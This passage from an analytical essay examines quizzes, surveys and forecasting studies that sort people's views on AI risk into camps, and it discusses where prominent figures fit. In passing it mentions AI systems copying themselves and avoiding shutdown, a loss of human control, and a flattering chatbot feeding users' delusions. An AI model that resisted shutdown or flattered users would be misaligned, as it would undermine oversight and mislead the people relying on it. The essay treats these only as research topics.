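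Better questions would not fully solve the problem, because a score from bad to good depends both on what someone expects and on how they judge it. Suppose two readers rate a future in which AI does most jobs. One thinks it 80 percent likely and rates it −5, while the other thinks it 40 percent likely and rates it −10. Multiplying likelihood by rating gives −4 for both, so they appear at the same point on the chart. If new evidence convinces both that this future is certain, one moves to −5 and the other to −10. They would seem to have agreed at first, though they had always disagreed about how bad this future would be.

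Some quizzes avoid this by asking mainly for predictions. *Singularity Possibilities Map* uses about 20 questions to match readers to one of 28 possible futures, ranging from shared abundance to catastrophe. Readers can decide for themselves whether to welcome the result. *Survey*, a LessWrong post, announces a pilot quiz that scores readers on six separate scales, including one on whether artificial systems could ever be conscious. Six scores preserve more of a person's answers but can't be plotted as a single dot on a flat chart.

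### What calibration would take

Another Hacker News reader asked whether the AI Compass had been calibrated by testing it on a large group of people, or by imagining how each archetype would answer and drawing a region around it. Several readers and the data visualisation blog FlowingData suspected that AI had written much of the quiz. One reader thought the quiz had misplaced the writer Matt Yglesias. It makes him the patron saint of the B2B SaaS Consultant, who expects AI to raise productivity by a single-digit percentage, but the reader believed Yglesias expects much more.

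One way to check the quiz is to give it to the people it names as patron saints of its archetypes. Simon Willison took it and got the Garage Tinkerer, the archetype that has him as its patron saint. If all 30 archetypes were equally likely, this would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time, so it is some evidence that the quiz places him correctly. But it is only one case, and a patron saint who matched somebody else would have had less reason to post about it.

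Calibrating a quiz would mean using real people's answers to find out what its scores correspond to. The developer would first need to give the quiz to a representative sample of the public, because otherwise the centre of the chart has no clear meaning. Debevc and colleagues point out that there is no reason to assume the centre of the Political Compass is the average view of any public, and that random answers also average out there. FlowingData's author landed near the middle of the AI Compass as the Org Chart Survivor, an employee made "AI Lead" on top of their actual job, and thought the result seemed about right. If the AI Compass is scored like the Political Compass, a visitor who clicked at random would tend to land in the same area.

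The developer would also have to check that people's answers to the questions on each axis are consistent with each other. If people who call AI overhyped on one question regularly call it transformative on the next, adding the two answers produces a score that doesn't describe their views. Retesting the same people a few weeks later would show how often their archetype changes when their opinions haven't.

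It is harder to ensure that an answer means the same thing whoever gives it. *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries* (2026) calls this its central assumption, and advises readers to treat its country scores for social liberalism as a ranking because the assumption holds too poorly for exact measurement. An AI quiz faces the same difficulty within a single country. A safety researcher and an illustrator may both strongly agree that AI is dangerous, though the researcher is thinking of losing control of it and the illustrator of losing work. The Political Compass has not solved these problems either, and *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) states that the test is not a scientific instrument.

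### Who takes the quiz

Calibrating a quiz requires a representative sample, which a website's visitors are not. The AI Future Compass publishes its visitors' combined results, which covered almost 600 anonymous responses when Imperfect encouraged readers to add more. People who find such a quiz through a technology forum or an AI blog probably care more about AI than most people do, and their beliefs may also differ from the public's.

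Collecting more responses doesn't correct the error that arises when people choose whether to take a quiz. Suppose 10 percent of the public think AI threatens human survival, and those people are five times as likely as everyone else to take the quiz. They will make up 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9), or about 36 percent, of the responses. The usual margin of error is about 4 percentage points with 600 responses and about 0.4 with 60,000, but the estimate is about 26 points too high in both cases. Pollsters reduce this error by choosing whom to ask.

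## Do people's views fall into these camps when they are measured?

Since 2023, researchers have asked AI experts and the public about their hopes and fears, had forecasters with opposing views work together, and compared papers from rival fields. Some of the results closely resemble the maps, but whether they support the maps depends on what counts as evidence of a camp.

People's views fall into camps only if two things are true. Answers to separate questions must go together, so that a person's view on one helps predict their view on another. People must also form clusters, with few of them in between. Adults' heights and weights meet the first condition but not the second, because the two are closely related but most adults are somewhere in the middle. If views on AI risk follow the same pattern, people differ by degree along an axis and don't form camps.

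### Clusters in evenly spread data

Researchers often use cluster analysis to look for groups of people with similar answers. In k-means, a common version, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, and a computer places that many centres among the answers. It assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nobody changes cluster. The procedure always divides people into clusters, even when their answers don't form separate groups.

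Suppose people's worry about AI is spread evenly from 0 to 100. If a researcher asks for two clusters, their centres are at 25 and 75, with the boundary at 50. The average squared distance between a person and the centre of their cluster drops from 833 to 208, or by 75 percent. With four clusters it drops by 94 percent. These reductions look impressive even though no gap separates one cluster from the next.

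A careful researcher also runs the procedure on artificial data that has no clusters and checks that the real answers do better. Repeating the analysis on a second sample is a weaker check, because the procedure would split people whose views are evenly spread at about 50 every time.

Opinion researchers often use a related method, latent class analysis, to find what PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* calls "hidden groups" in survey answers. The researchers in that article used it to sort the public into four types of belief about AI. The method assumes that within a class, a person's answer to one question doesn't help predict their answer to another. If people differ only in how worried they are, worried people will agree with most of the alarming statements and calm people with few. Their answers will then be correlated, and the method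 can account for this only by dividing people into levels of a single scale, such as calm, uneasy and alarmed. If the classes rank in a different order on different questions, one scale isn't enough. That should happen with doomers and ethicists, since doomers should worry more about extinction and ethicists more about biased software.

### Field's two outlooks

The survey result that most resembles a two-camp map comes from a small sample. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a graduate-level background or work experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a large machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

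The same people tended to agree that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this outlook "AI as a controllable tool", and the people who held it tended to want AGI sooner. People who believed that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves also tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field calls this second outlook "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

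Field's clusters are groups of statements, and Field did not test whether people also fall into groups. Many respondents evidently share beliefs with both outlooks. As 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. A person can consistently hold these two beliefs, one from each outlook, by thinking a danger is exaggerated but still wanting somebody to work on it. The links between statements can also be weak. Field drew one wherever the correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other.

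Some of the pattern may come from whom Field asked. Safety researchers made up about 9 percent of the sample, and most of them had taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey. They disagreed much more strongly than everyone else with the claims that risks are overstated and that people can always turn AI off. That difference alone would have produced a correlation of about 0.15 between the two answers, even if they had been unrelated within each group.

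The professions differ most on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, where safety researchers average 1.57 and industry staff 3.57. The difference is about 1.7 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). As a rough guide, two equal groups whose answers follow bell curves form two humps only if their averages are more than 2 standard deviations apart. So even a sample split evenly between safety researchers and industry staff might not show two humps.

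Field suggests that some skepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AIs more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of other respondents. But causation could run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also gave respondents one of four short passages at random, including a leading researcher's case for concern and a news article that did not mention AGI. Opinions barely changed, and the passages had no clear effect. This result doesn't support Field's explanation, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test of the effect of familiarity.

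Later writers have overstated what the data show about the two outlooks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites Field as having identified "two polarized camps" among AI experts, but Field found correlations between statements, which don't establish that the experts themselves divide into two groups.

### What researchers worry about most

If researchers divided into the camps on the maps, many of them should name the same few worries in a large survey. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 survey responses from the summer of 2024, which the team first described in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). The team invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They then sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories.

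The largest category, malicious use, had only 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Existential risk had 3.4 percent and alignment and control had 4.0, so the doomers' main concerns came to at most 7.4 percent. The ethicists' concerns were also spread out, with 4.5 percent for bias, 4.0 for privacy and 3.9 for concentrated power. Hype, the skeptics' complaint, had 5.1 percent.

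O'Donovan and colleagues treat the figure for existential risk as evidence that this risk gets too much attention. Few researchers put extinction first, but more of them may take it seriously. Someone who thinks extinction has a one in ten chance and misuse is certain could reasonably answer "misuse".

The research project AI Impacts asked researchers for probabilities instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports 2,778 researchers' forecasts from October 2023. According to Field's summary, roughly 40 percent of them put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues object that a question about the probability of extinction excludes other ways of thinking about risk. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the ethicists on the maps, criticizes the survey for leaving out the two main conferences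 on AI ethics.

So the apparent size of the worried camp can range from about 3 percent to about 40 percent, depending on the question. Neither sample is fully representative. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was in English, and only 5,318 of the people invited finished it. In the final sample, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations, and people at AI companies, who often appear on the maps, were a minority.

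The survey does test one of the maps' main ideas, that boosters and doomers both believe in AGI. Just over half of the researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24 percent disagreed. Believers were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their chief worry (5 percent versus 1 percent) and less likely to name hype (2 percent versus 10 percent). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Belief in AGI therefore goes with both the doomers' fear of existential risk and the boosters' wish for fast development, as the three-camp essay on LessWrong would predict.

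The survey only partly supports the essay. The essay claimed that AGI may be only a few years away, but the survey question had no timeline, as Tech Brew (2025) noted, so a person who expects AGI in 2150 could call it inevitable. Field's small industry group also fits the essay badly. Its members were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but they averaged only 2.29 out of 5 on whether existing methods can produce AGI, below the academics and well below the safety researchers. On the maps, people who doubt both the danger and the power of AI count as skeptics, not boosters.

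Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5 percent named privacy as their chief worry, compared with 2 percent of those who didn't, although most maps place this worry among people who think talk of AGI distracts from present harms.

### People who expect both good and harm

Another way to sort people is by how much benefit and how much risk they see. Bao, Krause and colleagues, in *Whose AI?*, did this for a representative sample of 2,700 Americans. In 2025 Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a comparison of 2,352 AI scientists with the public. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise its five profiles:

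| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists sees both high risks and high benefits, so a chart that averages the two, such as the AI Compass, does not show their view. Hoffman's bloomers come closer to describing this group, but he places them on a line as moderates rather than as people with two strong opinions.

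The percentages don't show whether there are gaps between the ambivalent scientists and the positive ones. Only about five of the scientists fit the indifferent profile, which is hardly enough to make a camp. Regardless of any gaps, scientists are about twice as likely as the public to be ambivalent and nearly five times as likely to be positive, so a map based on experts' opinions would be a poor guide to everyone else's.

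### Opponents who work together

The surveys measure what people believe but reveal little about why. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to find out by recruiting 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in March 2024, describes eight weeks in which the two sides read, forecast and argued with each other. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. The concerned side consisted of AI specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism.

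At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 percent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 percent. After eight weeks, the medians were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. Many participants did not attribute the changes to the arguments they had heard.

The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so it left out people with views in between. This gap is therefore not evidence that people's views cluster into camps. The project is better evidence about what separates people who are already far apart, and it tested four explanations for their disagreement.

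Misunderstanding explained little of the disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, weighting each possible answer by its likelihood, the participants expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap between the two sides by about 1.2 percentage points.

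Long-run expectations mattered much more. The skeptics gave a 90 percent chance, and the concerned side 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned side's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics saw a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being over the next thousand years, and the concerned side saw a 40 percent chance. These estimates are close partly because they count more kinds of bad outcome and cover a longer period.

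These people are not skeptics in the maps' sense, because they expected AI to become very capable. Their position on Schubert's grid, which measures progress towards AGI, would depend on which milestone counted. They agree with the doomers about when AI will cover 95 percent of economically relevant domains, but the two groups' forecasts for the end of human control are four centuries apart.

The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned side started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A commenter on the institute's post objected that this trust may not be a general habit of mind, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who predicts continuity.

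Another result suggests that social ties affect these beliefs. For both sides, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. People expected to learn about the danger of AI partly by watching their peers, as Justen's account of tribes would suggest. This might reflect sensible deference to people they trust, or loyalty.

Other work by the institute also found that views were hard to change. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger tournament held in 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months and neither side materially changed the other's views. By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. Superforecasters had given that outcome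 a 2.3 percent chance, and specialists 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the actual results, and specialists 24.6 percent.

Both sides expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the less worried side underestimated its pace more. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. The accuracy scores cover energy and weapons as well as AI, so accuracy on the AI questions alone might still be related to those beliefs.

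*Introducing LEAP* (2025), on the Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel, reports no systematic differences between the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals, and few between experts and superforecasters. The big differences were in how much progress people expected. Leaders of the top AI companies expected significantly more than the median expert, who expected much more than the public did, so these groups fit on a single axis in that order.

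### Disagreement among safety experts

Maps usually put people who worry about losing control of AI in a single camp. *Big Picture AI Safety*, FAR AI's 2024 set of 17 interviews with safety experts, shows how varied the views in that camp are. The interviewer asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, and what the field had done wrong.

Seven people thought the first human-level AI would be much like the language models of the time, with improvements, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven broadly accepted the standard story, in which an AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others feared extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Four thought a very fast transition to superhuman AI was likely, and one thought it unlikely. They also disagreed about strategy. The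 mistakes they named included helping the leading AI companies, relying too much on theory, and campaigning for a pause.

The numbers don't add up to 17 because the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone, so a person missing from a count did not necessarily disagree. The interviewer also chose people partly for their diversity of opinion, which makes disagreement more likely. But the sample also understates disagreement, because nobody was available from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, whose people most maps use to define the camp.

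Later surveys suggest that safety researchers do have a higher opinion of current methods than their colleagues. Field's safety researchers averaged 3.57 out of 5 on whether existing methods can produce AGI, and the academics averaged 2.40. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of a leading AI association in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. These opinions can change quickly, however. The AI Impacts respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. A newer AI Impacts survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". If a whole profession moves along an axis this quickly, a person can change cells on the map without changing position relative to anybody else.

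### What the two fields publish

Researchers can check what people say about each other against the text of published papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers on AI ethics and 1,780 on AI safety. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. Safety has no comparable conference, so they extended an existing collection with papers from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers.

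The vocabularies differ much as the two-camp story would suggest. Words about injustice, racial disparity and facial recognition are typical of the ethics papers, while the safety papers have more about catastrophe, adversarial attacks and technical failure. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found seven kinds of risk that both fields study:

- AI systems whose workings nobody can explain
- poorly specified requirements for what a system should do
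- unreliable benchmarks and results that others can't reproduce
- inadequate governance
- a lack of transparency about data
- systems that meet data unlike what they were trained on
- malicious use

Where ethics and safety research overlap, they often share a problem but not an approach. Both try to explain AI systems, for example. Ethics researchers ask whether a person refused a loan could understand the decision and act on it, while safety researchers try to read a model's internal workings so that they can monitor and control it.

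The two collections have also grown more alike over the years, mostly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured this by converting each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checking how close the lists were. They warn that part of the recent rise in similarity may come from researchers using AI to write, since this makes everybody's prose more alike.

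This study can't show that the two fields are natural groups, because it sorted the papers by source before comparing them. A single annotator assigned the risks. The "safety" papers are also a poor stand-in for "doomer" views, since they most often deal with faulty design and evaluation, and the collection leaves out blog posts, including those on LessWrong, where much of the argument about extinction takes place. The overlap is therefore only weak evidence about the camps that argued over the pause letter, though it is strong evidence about the two research fields.

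### Which axes the measurements support

The best-supported axis is whether people can keep control of advanced AI, which most maps leave out. This question separates Field's two outlooks, and the two sides in the forecasting project disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction. The axis also appears in a scheme that wasn't built from survey data. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts' published statements into three doctrines. People who hold the dominance doctrine expect whoever first builds superintelligence to overpower every rival, while people who hold the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of it. Both groups expect AI to become enormously powerful soon, but they differ over whether its operators can control it. The third doctrine, replacement, covers everyone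 who thinks AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the economic or political order. Amadori and colleagues accept that the boundaries are sometimes porous and that many experts hedge between doctrines, as one would expect if people were spread along an axis.

Most quadrant charts separate belief in AI's power from judgements of its value, and survey evidence gives this some support. According to PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks*, a representative sample of Germans rated many scenarios, and how likely a scenario seemed had little or no correlation with how risky or beneficial it seemed. But this finding compares scenarios, while a quadrant chart compares people, so the people who expect the most from AI may still be the ones who fear it most.

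Party seems to have been only weakly related to opinions about AI researchers, at least until 2025. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* draws on a national panel of US adults between 2023 and 2025. Respondents viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, largely because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences, but their views of AI scientists were less politicised. This fits Saunders's picture of a division that cuts across both parties. The data don't cover the politicians and donors on his chart, or how voters have felt since AI became an election issue.

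The axis of power, which separates ethicists and populists from the rest, remains largely untested. O'Donovan and colleagues found that most researchers think the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities, and that most want advanced models to be open source. Because most researchers agree on these questions, their answers may not divide them into camps. To test the axis, researchers would need to find out whether people who worry about corporate power worry less about extinction. A question that asks for one chief worry can't show this, because anyone who names corporate power can't also name extinction. Kapoor and colleagues' axis of bottlenecks has only indirect support, from the skeptical forecasters who expected very capable AI in this century but a slow change in who runs the world.

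## Whom do the maps misplace, and where do their authors put themselves?

A map can have well-chosen axes and still put someone in the wrong camp. Each camp combines several beliefs, and some of the best-known people in the debate hold beliefs from more than one camp. The table places eight of them on four maps. From left to right, the columns use the camps in Adam David Long's LessWrong essay *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*; the camps in the New York Times essay that Schneier on Security reprints; Reid Hoffman's four camps, as Knowledge at Wharton reported them; and Morris's four narratives. Plain type marks the mapmaker's own placements, and italics mark inferences from the mapmaker's definitions and the person's stated views.

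| Person | Doomers, realists, boosters (2023) | Doomsayers, reformers, warriors (2023) | Doomers, gloomers, zoomers, bloomers (2025) | Hype, Doom, Denial, Normalcy (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Booster (tentatively) | Warrior | *Bloomer* | Hype and Doom |
| Dario Amodei | *Booster or doomer* | *Doomsayer or warrior* | *Bloomer* | Hype and Doom |
| Yoshua Bengio | Doomer | Doomsayer | *Doomer* | *Doom* |
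| Yann LeCun | Booster | *No clear camp* | *Zoomer* | *Hype or Normalcy* |
| Melanie Mitchell | Realist | *Reformer* | *Gloomer* | *Denial or Normalcy* |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | *Realist* | *Reformer* | *No clear camp* | Normalcy and Denial |
| Reid Hoffman | Booster | Warrior | Bloomer | *Hype* |

The mapmakers made only 12 of these 28 placements. The other 16 are guesses, of the kind any reader makes when applying a map to someone new, and they often name more than one possible camp. Only Bengio lands in much the same camp on every map, though he too is hard to place.

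### The heads of AI companies

Lewis Smith, the LessWrong reader who proposed a third axis, thought outsiders were most confused by the companies' own argument that AI is very risky and that we should build it very fast. Amodei has explained how he came to hold both views.

In 2025 Amodei told Big Technology, a technology newsletter, that he was among the most bullish people in the field about how fast AI would improve. He bases this on scaling laws, the regular gains that researchers get from adding computing power, data and model size. His colleague Jack Clark said that if you assume the technology will work and become as smart as a person, you can't help worrying about safety. Amodei's high hopes and his fear therefore rest on the same belief about what AI will be able to do. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, he said that developers grow these models more than they build them, which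 makes them hard to control. A doomer could accept all of this, but not his conclusion that his team had to do a good job of building the models.

Amodei also shares something with nearly every other camp. His father died in 2006 of an illness that was then fatal in half of cases, and within four years a new treatment could cure 95 percent of them. He cites this when people accuse him of wanting to slow progress, and accelerationists likewise argue that people die when progress is delayed. In a 2023 talk covered by Fortune (2023), he listed bias and misinformation as the short-term risks of AI, ahead of misuse in biology and the dangers of still more capable models. He shares the populists' worry about jobs, having warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar positions, and he has called for limits on chip exports to China, as the warriors do.

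He also worries about concentrated power, which most maps treat as the ethicists' concern, so he could fit in any camp except the skeptics'. In an interview described by Rogelberg (2026), he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making the decisions about AI. He also said on a podcast that chance had helped decide who ended up leading the field (Fortune, 2026).

This background helps explain his anger at the word "doomer". Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, defines "doomerism" as the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, as a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He blames the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 for a backlash against the whole subject. He is plainly not a doomer by his own definition. Yglesias (2024), in *What the AI debate is really about*, makes a similar point about most people who raise safety concerns, observing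 that nobody calls a person who wants power companies regulated an "electricity doomer".

But the label "doomer" covers policy as well as belief, and Amodei's policy has changed. In 2025, the complaint "This guy's a doomer. He wants to slow things down" angered him. In 2026 he published a post arguing that companies must "pace the frontier", which the blogger Scott Alexander interprets as coordinating to slow AI progress. Altman said he agreed with the need for it, according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate* (2026). Within days, the magazine column *Alarmist Intelligence* (Prasannarajan, 2026) treated Amodei's warnings as part of a new wave of doomerism. That is wrong if a doomer is someone certain of catastrophe, but defensible if a doomer is someone who wants AI development slowed because it might end in catastrophe.

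Some critics would classify the company heads by their interests rather than their stated beliefs. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws public attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives grow extremely rich. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the warnings cannot be a sales tactic, because company heads gave them before they had companies, and in some cases before there was an industry. Experts with no stake are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*,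 also cites Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training language models and whom Justen lists as head of safety at a US government centre. Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Alexander gives good evidence that the warnings are sincere. This doesn't answer Lennard's argument, because a sincere warning can still draw attention away from a data centre. A company head's interests could also still affect which remedies they prefer. Altman may believe in the danger and also favour rules that his company can afford better than a start-up can. He could therefore belong with both the doomers and the warriors.

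Smith tried to place Altman by his conduct. He estimated in 2023 that Altman was giving at most a fifth of OpenAI's resources to alignment, and reasoned that Altman could presumably have given more, so he must have thought the amount about right for the risk. The inference fails if competition limits Altman's choices. A chief executive who would like every company to spend half its resources on safety may still spend a fifth, because a rival would take the lead if only his company spent more. Altman's support for pacing the frontier would fit this explanation, but it would also fit a rise in his estimate of the danger since 2023.

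### Two worries, in different orders

Long classifies Bengio by his fear of extinction, as do Schneier and Sanders, and all three leave out the worry about AI and power that Smith saw in him. Their three-camp maps cannot show both worries in one person, because each map uses one worry to identify doomers and the other to identify opponents. Schneier and Sanders come close to admitting this when they write that a civilisation should be able to tackle more than one problem at a time, and that people who fear extinction should also object to being profiled and exploited now.

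The omission matters because a person with both worries can accept fewer policies than someone with only one. Suppose a government proposes to license a single trusted company to build the most dangerous systems. Someone who fears only extinction may welcome this because it ends the race, while someone who fears only concentrated power may prefer to release the systems to everybody. A person with both fears has reason to reject both plans and look for a third, such as public or international control. A reader who knows Bengio only as a doomer would probably expect him to accept the single-company plan.

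Melanie Mitchell is also hard to place. Long counted her as a realist after the Toronto debate. He later heard an interview in which she granted that existential risk was possible but gave it a lower priority than other issues. Sorting people by their answer to a yes-or-no resolution, or by their chief worry, hides this view.

People who agree on how likely extinction is can still disagree about how much priority it deserves. Suppose two people both put the chance at 1 percent, but one thinks that research done now could halve it, while the other thinks that nobody can do useful work on the problem until more dangerous systems exist to study. The first should rank extinction near the top of the list, and the second could reasonably put job losses and disinformation first. They would land in opposite camps. Mitchell and Bengio do disagree about the facts, since her doubts are partly about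 how soon AI could threaten humanity. But the camps make it look as though she thinks the danger is impossible and he thinks nothing else matters.

### An optimist who doubts language models

Long counts LeCun as a booster, but LeCun did not expect AGI within a few years, as the boosters did. A reader pointed out that LeCun had called large language models an off-ramp on the road to AI and had said that nobody had yet built a system as smart as a cat. On Schubert's grid of speed and danger, those views would put him in the cell for slow progress and little risk, where Long had trouble finding anyone to place.

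Calling LeCun a skeptic would also mislead readers. In 2025 he still thought human-level AI needed further breakthroughs, but he was trying to make them. According to *Prometheans 100+*, a directory of people in AI, he left Meta late that year to found AMI Labs, which raised over $1 billion in its first funding round to develop systems that understand the physical world instead of predicting text. People who think AI is a bubble may agree with people who think the industry has chosen the wrong method that language models are overrated, but only the first group would advise against investing in AI.

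Someone who doubts that current methods will be enough may still believe that AI is dangerous. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind shared LeCun's view in 2025 that more breakthroughs were needed, but he had also signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, which LeCun dismisses. A map that sorted people by whether they think current methods will be enough would put Hassabis beside LeCun and at the opposite end from Amodei, even though Hassabis and Amodei signed the same warning.

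The axis of spiritual significance makes sense of the odd team LeCun and Mitchell made in Toronto. From the New World places AI optimists near people who raise short-term concerns on this axis, so the two would be close to each other. Neither treats the arrival of AGI as the central event of human history.

### Narayanan and Kapoor

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) try to correct readers who often take the phrase "AI as normal technology" to mean that AI is nothing special. Cars and social media were normal technologies too, and they changed society in ways that few people foresaw. Chatbots have already produced surprises, such as the delusions that some users develop in long conversations with a flattering model, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation did not arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that "AI as Technology"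 might have been a better title, though they doubt it would have conveyed their point.

Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, not when a laboratory develops it. Between development and deployment, companies, regulators and users make a long series of decisions, and each one gives society a chance to shape the outcome. Many limits on AI's power therefore lie outside the system, and an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. Doomers and boosters tend to assume that the outcome depends mainly on how capable AI becomes. Skeptics often share that assumption but are calmer because they expect less capability. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption, so they don't belong halfway between these camps. They even warn that readers who came round to their view out of disappointment with GPT-5, an OpenAI model released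 in 2025, may not have understood that view.

Narayanan and Kapoor bear some responsibility for the confusion. Until September 2025 their newsletter was called AI Snake Oil, a name that would lead any mapmaker to class them as skeptics, and it dealt mostly with present and near-term effects. They then changed both the name and the focus. They have also given different impressions of how many people agree with them. In 2025 they wrote that many people implicitly share their view of how AI affects society, so widely that some readers found it almost a truism. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues wrote that there was little thinking in the part of their chart where this view sits. The two statements are compatible if many people accept the idea and few work on it. Whether that quadrant looks crowded or nearly empty then depends on whether the chart counts believers or research programmes.

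### Placements that go out of date

Hoffman went from "warrior" in 2023 to "bloomer" in January 2025 mostly because he chose the second label himself. Schneier and Sanders had put him among the warriors, quoting him as saying that the answer was "not to slow down technology but to accelerate it". A bloomer drives forward while tapping the brakes. Yet in an interview that same January, in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI* (Goldman, 2025), he said that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown why America must stay at the forefront of AI. At Wharton he compared AI to a World Cup match between the United States and China in which Europe was trying to be the referee. Schneier and Sanders could have quoted either remark to keep him among the warriors.

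Other people did change their positions. In the late 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible. By 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI, but he never found an answer that satisfied him. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation Open Philanthropy, sharply criticized Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. Four years later his foundation made AI risk an official focus, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic. Justen describes him as going from doubting the AI safety movement to funding it to working for a company that some in the movement consider hypocritical. A map that once placed him correctly could have been wrong a few years later.

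A person can also end up in the wrong cell by keeping the same view of AI capability, which is partly a factual matter, while the facts change quickly. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR tracks the length of the tasks, largely in software, that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. METR reports that it is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Someone who said in 2023 that AI could not do a day's skilled work unaided was right at the time, but the same claim is now false for many software tasks.

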